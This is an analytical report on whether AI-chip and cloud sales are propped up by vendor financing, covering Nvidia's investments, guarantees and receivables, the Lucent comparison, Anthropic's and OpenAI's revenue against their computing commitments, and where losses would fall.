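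Defenders reply that a shareholder loses money if the demand turns out to be false. But a small shareholding is weak protection against overselling, because the seller can earn more from the sale than it loses on its shares. Suppose the $60 of chips cost $20 to make, so the chipmaker earns $40 on the sale. If the lab fails and the $20 stake becomes worthless, the chipmaker is still $20 ahead.

A cloud provider, by contrast, pays for the chips at the start and collects the lab's $100 over several years. If the lab fails after paying $20, the provider is $40 short and owns used chips. The provider therefore has good reason to stop a lab from ordering more than it can pay for, so Grogan's argument fits chipmakers better than the hyperscalers he directs it at. Guarantees can put a chipmaker in a similar position. Morningstar raises the possibility that Nvidia could push chips onto CoreWeave to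 meet a quarterly sales target, but notes that Nvidia would itself suffer from the glut because it has promised to take CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032.

Later events have also undermined Grogan's evidence on prices. In November 2026, public investors bought Anthropic shares at a price well above the value Amazon had recorded for its own stake. They may have overpaid, but Amazon did not set the price.

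The Chinese lab DeepSeek is also weak evidence for his claim that American labs spend needlessly. The cost he quotes for its R1 model, under $6 million, excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. It also gives little indication of the cost of serving hundreds of millions of users.

Baker's complaint about these stakes concerns share prices more than demand. Amazon traded at about 21 times its reported profits in November 2026, but he puts the multiple near 40 when counting only profits from operations. Alphabet's multiples are roughly 15 and 20. Paper gains on AI labs make both companies look cheaper than their businesses alone would. The gains do not inflate cloud revenue, so a forecaster who relies on revenue can ignore them.

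### The Lucent comparison

Lucent Technologies made equipment for telephone networks. In the late 1990s it lent money to new, loss-making carriers so that they could buy its switches, and rivals such as Nortel did much the same. Lucent booked the sales while the carriers still owed the money. When the carriers failed, Lucent lost the customers and wrote off billions of dollars, according to Siebert in *The AI Financing Panic Is Missing the Real Risk*. Tunguz found that Lucent's revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, a drop of 69%. Bad loans explain only part of the drop, because telecoms spending collapsed across the industry and Lucent spun off two large businesses, Avaya and Agere, in those years.

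Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a seven-page memo in November 2025. *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* explains that the memo responded to an online essay whose author had used AI to analyse Nvidia's accounts and concluded that customers could not pay. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, was also attacking the company at the time. *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* quotes the memo: "unlike Lucent, NVIDIA does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". Nvidia argued that Lucent's customers had years to repay, while its own customers pay within 53 days. Siebert finds this persuasive and calls such a debt an ordinary receivable, meaning an unpaid invoice.

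The 53-day figure is evidence against the claim that Nvidia's customers cannot pay their bills, but it does not show where the money comes from. A cloud provider can pay on time with a loan that Nvidia has guaranteed, or with fees from a lab in which Nvidia has just invested. Nvidia has also moved closer to Lucent's practice since the memo. In addition to the guarantee, the press reports that Axios relayed in July 2026 described a possible deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips.

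Some defenders now accept the label. Parekh, in *AI*, calls Nvidia's role "pragmatic vendor financing at unprecedented scale" and defends it on the ground that Nvidia has the cash flow to sustain it. That cash flow distinguishes Nvidia from Lucent and is a good reason to expect it to survive a customer's default. But it does not show that the orders reflect real demand, because a seller with more cash can support orders its customers cannot afford for longer.

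Critics worry about what happens when the support stops. In *The Bank of Nvidia*, Dayen (2026) likens chip purchases to deposits that Nvidia lends against. The introduction to *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) describes the arrangement as a Jenga tower and raises the question of what will happen if it collapses.

### Where the two sides part

Much of this dispute comes down to four questions of fact.

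1. How much of their own sales do the sellers fund? The answer depends on whether one counts only cash invested, adds loans and guarantees, or follows Baker and counts every sale to a subsidised customer.
2. Do end customers pay enough? Parekh considers this the real test: whether the suppliers' support leads to "revenues that stick".
3. How firm are the commitments? New Left Review wrote in 2026 that nobody knew what proportion was firm, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company. Anthropic's prospectus has since made much of its share public.
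4. Who bears the losses if demand falls short? Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on November 16, 2026 that AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets exceed $3 trillion and have grown faster than their recorded debt. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports his warning that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who would take the losses.

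## What company accounts and contracts show

### How much of their own sales the sellers fund

Nvidia paid $58.1 billion in cash for other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Buying stakes could therefore have funded at most that much of Nvidia's sales in the period. Nvidia reported sales of $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the three quarters, a total of $293.6 billion.

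$58.1 billion ÷ $293.6 billion = 19.8%

Nvidia would therefore have funded a fifth of its sales if all the money had gone to customers and they had spent it all on Nvidia's products. The true share is lower, because some of the money went to infrastructure financiers and other private companies. But this upper limit has risen fast. In the same nine months of 2025, Nvidia spent $4.95 billion on shares, less than 5% of its sales in the second and third quarters alone.

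In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia recorded net gains of $1.8 billion on its shareholdings, after a $1 billion loss on shares without a public market price.

Nvidia also supports customers without buying shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In*, tracked the main forms over one quarter:

| | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 | Status in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion | $20 billion | Not yet paid |
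| Commitments to neoclouds | $36 billion | $32 billion | Conditional |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | $118.0 billion | No payments made |
| Customers' unpaid bills | $63.1 billion | $81.0 billion | Owed to Nvidia |

Customers' unpaid bills weaken Nvidia's November 2025 argument that they pay within 53 days. These bills equaled about 60 days of sales in July 2026 and 64 in October. At 53 days, customers would have owed Nvidia about $67 billion in October, so the slower payment amounts to nearly $14 billion of extra credit. The longer terms are still vendor financing, although Nvidia gave them to buyers with investment-grade ratings, who will probably pay.

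The guarantees mostly support future orders, so dividing them by past sales would be misleading. The largest, for up to $105 billion, helps OpenAI secure about 4.25 gigawatts at a campus in Ohio. Van Nieuwerburgh and New Street Research estimate $23 billion to $35 billion of Nvidia systems per gigawatt, which would bring Nvidia about $100 billion to $150 billion in sales from that campus. Most or all of those sales could depend on the guarantee, even if Nvidia never pays anything under it.

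Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2026 that the labs would account for about a quarter of its business the following year, Fortune reported. That is more than the fifth that share purchases could have funded, but well short of Baker's claim that the bulk of Nvidia's chips went to companies it subsidised. For his claim to hold on Kress's figure, neoclouds and other supported customers would have to account for at least another quarter of the business.

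### What the labs' customers pay

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Some of the revenue comes from Amazon, which is also one of Anthropic's suppliers.

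The payments ahead are much larger, at $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $377.7 billion from then to the end of 2030. The table shows how much of Anthropic's revenue they would take up if sales grew at a steady rate from the third-quarter level.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Share taken by commitments | Revenue, October 2027 to December 2030 | Share taken by commitments |
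|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $77 billion | 91% | $384 billion | 98% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 80% | $671 billion | 56% |
| 15% | $98 billion | 72% | $1,175 billion | 32% |

Anthropic grew by about 47% in the third quarter, so all three rates would be a sharp slowdown. At 10% a quarter, it could probably pay its suppliers after a tight first year. At 5%, which is still more than 20% a year, it would have almost nothing left for staff or more computing. New contracts would raise the shares, and cancelling some existing ones would lower them.

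OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. Even if it met those targets, growing at that steady rate, it would take in about $760 billion from customers over the five years, which would not cover its projected $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure.

If revenue grew more slowly, at 50% a year, it would total about $475 billion over the five years, some $285 billion less. If spending stayed the same, OpenAI would then need roughly twice the $278 billion of outside cash in its July projection. It could order less, but its suppliers would then lose sales they are already building for.

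Share prices are a poor substitute for these figures. Statistical bubble tests usually look for periods of explosive price growth, in which departures from the normal path get larger instead of fading. A positive result is compatible with strong demand for the product. If the test compares prices with earnings, a negative result doesn't show that demand is strong, because a chipmaker's earnings include the sales it helped to finance. A low ratio of price to expected earnings has the same weakness. That ratio fell for US shares in the year to November 2026 because expected earnings rose, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's latest stability report (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*).

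### How firm the orders are

The two labs have signed or reportedly signed contracts worth about $964 billion with four cloud companies, counting only those with a published value.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | — | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $44.9 billion | $294.9 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $110.0 billion | $248.0 billion |
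| Google | — | $121.3 billion | $121.3 billion |

These are values at signing, so the amounts still in backlog are smaller.

Even a binding contract with no exit clause does not guarantee payment, because the customer may be unable to pay. Oracle has the most at stake with a single lab. Spread evenly over five years, its contract with OpenAI would cost the lab $60 billion a year from 2027, well above OpenAI's expected revenue for all of 2026. Amazon's orders are split between two labs, but both labs depend on the same market.

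Anthropic can withdraw more easily from some suppliers than from others. Cape Fear Advisors found that the contracts it can exit are with companies that rent it Nvidia-powered capacity, the largest being the SpaceXAI agreement. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could therefore cut its use of Nvidia's chips well before it could reduce its minimum payments to Amazon and Google.

The known setbacks have different causes. Microsoft's capacity is late because of a supply problem. A smaller investment replaced Nvidia's $100 billion letter to OpenAI, which reduced the promised funding but did not cancel an order. More recently, Nvidia has had trouble raising money from outside lenders.

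On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. Nvidia would reportedly cover up to 25% of each deal with a residual value guarantee, and the lenders would supply the money. On November 13, The New York Times reported that no loans had closed and that at least one of the six firms was discussing leaving. Cape Fear Advisors cited other press reports that lenders wanted more protection than Nvidia was offering and that the first deal might slip to January 2027 or later.

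The delay reflects the borrowers' credit more than a lack of interest in AI among lenders. In October 2026 SpaceX, which has investment-grade ratings, signed a commitment letter for a $40 billion lease of computing equipment. Apollo and Goldman Sachs led the deal, and BlackRock and KKR joined it, so four of the platform's six firms were willing to finance AI chips for a borrower they trusted. They have been less willing to finance them for weaker borrowers, even with Nvidia covering part of any loss.

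This evidence also partly supports the defenders, because the platform had made no loans and so cannot have financed any of the $115.8 billion of sales Nvidia reported that month. But Nvidia may have to offer larger guarantees or accept fewer orders from weak customers if it counts on the platform to finance future sales. Nvidia has already become more careful with neoclouds, and its commitments now take effect only after the neocloud has arranged financing, installed the chips and passed acceptance checks.

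### Who would bear the losses

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve published its first close study of borrowing for data centres in its Financial Stability Report. The study covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these companies had over $1 trillion of leases that they had signed but not yet started, and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

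The Fed warned that these sums are "not directly comparable" with debt and are undiscounted, meaning that a dollar due in twenty years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. At 5% interest, $1 billion due in twenty years is worth about $377 million today. The total also includes the maximum amount of guarantees, which the companies would pay only if another party defaulted.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings for dates near June 30, 2026, and reached $3.18 trillion:

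- $1.14 trillion of leases yet to start, including $329.1 billion at Microsoft;
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, including $707.0 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia;
- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, mostly from Alphabet, Broadcom and Meta.

Guarantees for other companies are thus about 4% of the total. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee in August, after the dates of those filings. Adding the full $105 billion from that guarantee raises the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7%. Some of the rest has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's contracts include energy and content as well as computing supplies.

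The guarantees, at 4% or 7% of the $3 trillion, understate how much of that total depends on weaker companies. They cover only the support that the seven companies have formally promised to others, but the companies' leases and chip orders also expose them to the labs. For example, a cloud provider that leases a building to serve OpenAI owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays its bill. That lease appears among the provider's own commitments, although the provider may have signed it because of an order from a lab.

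#### Nvidia's Ohio guarantee

The guarantee covers OpenAI's leases at PORTS-Pike, a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in southern Ohio. The $105 billion cap is less than half of the figure that press reports had given in July. Cape Fear Advisors set out the terms, which work as follows:

1. SB Energy finishes a building and OpenAI's lease on it begins. Only then does Nvidia's guarantee for that building take effect. Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal 2029, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029.
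2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. Without such a default, Nvidia owes nothing.
3. The landlord finds a new tenant or sells. Nvidia pays only the amount by which the proceeds fall short of the guaranteed minimum value of the lease. If the minimum were $10 billion and a new lease recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion.
4. OpenAI must repay Nvidia, although an insolvent company might have little to repay it with.

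Nvidia's exposure grows as buildings open and then shrinks over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent. A guarantee also ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, but the public version of the contract omits the required level.

S&P, the credit rating agency, treats only part of the guarantee as debt, which it calculates by comparing the guaranteed minimum with its own estimate of what each building would be worth. It adds $4.2 billion to Nvidia's debt in fiscal 2029, rising to about $37.7 billion in fiscal 2032, or 36% of the maximum.

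Nvidia could afford either figure at its current profits. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even the full $105 billion equals less than five months of profit. But if OpenAI defaulted, demand for AI would probably be weak, so new tenants would be scarce, and Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its stakes would be falling too. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" through its sales and its investments. The guarantee would add a third loss at the same time.

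#### From cash flow to debt

Much of the remaining risk is moving to lenders. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, strong cash flow had limited the large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans.

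The leases connect the technology companies to these lenders. A developer signs a creditworthy tenant, or a less creditworthy one with a strong guarantor, and borrows against the expected rent to pay for construction. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier parts of that debt end up with high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a wider group of borrowers that includes the technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities.

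If a lab cut its spending, its cloud providers would probably absorb the first losses. Lenders would lose money where the tenant was financially weak and no large company had guaranteed the lease, or where the guarantee covered only part of the building's lost value.
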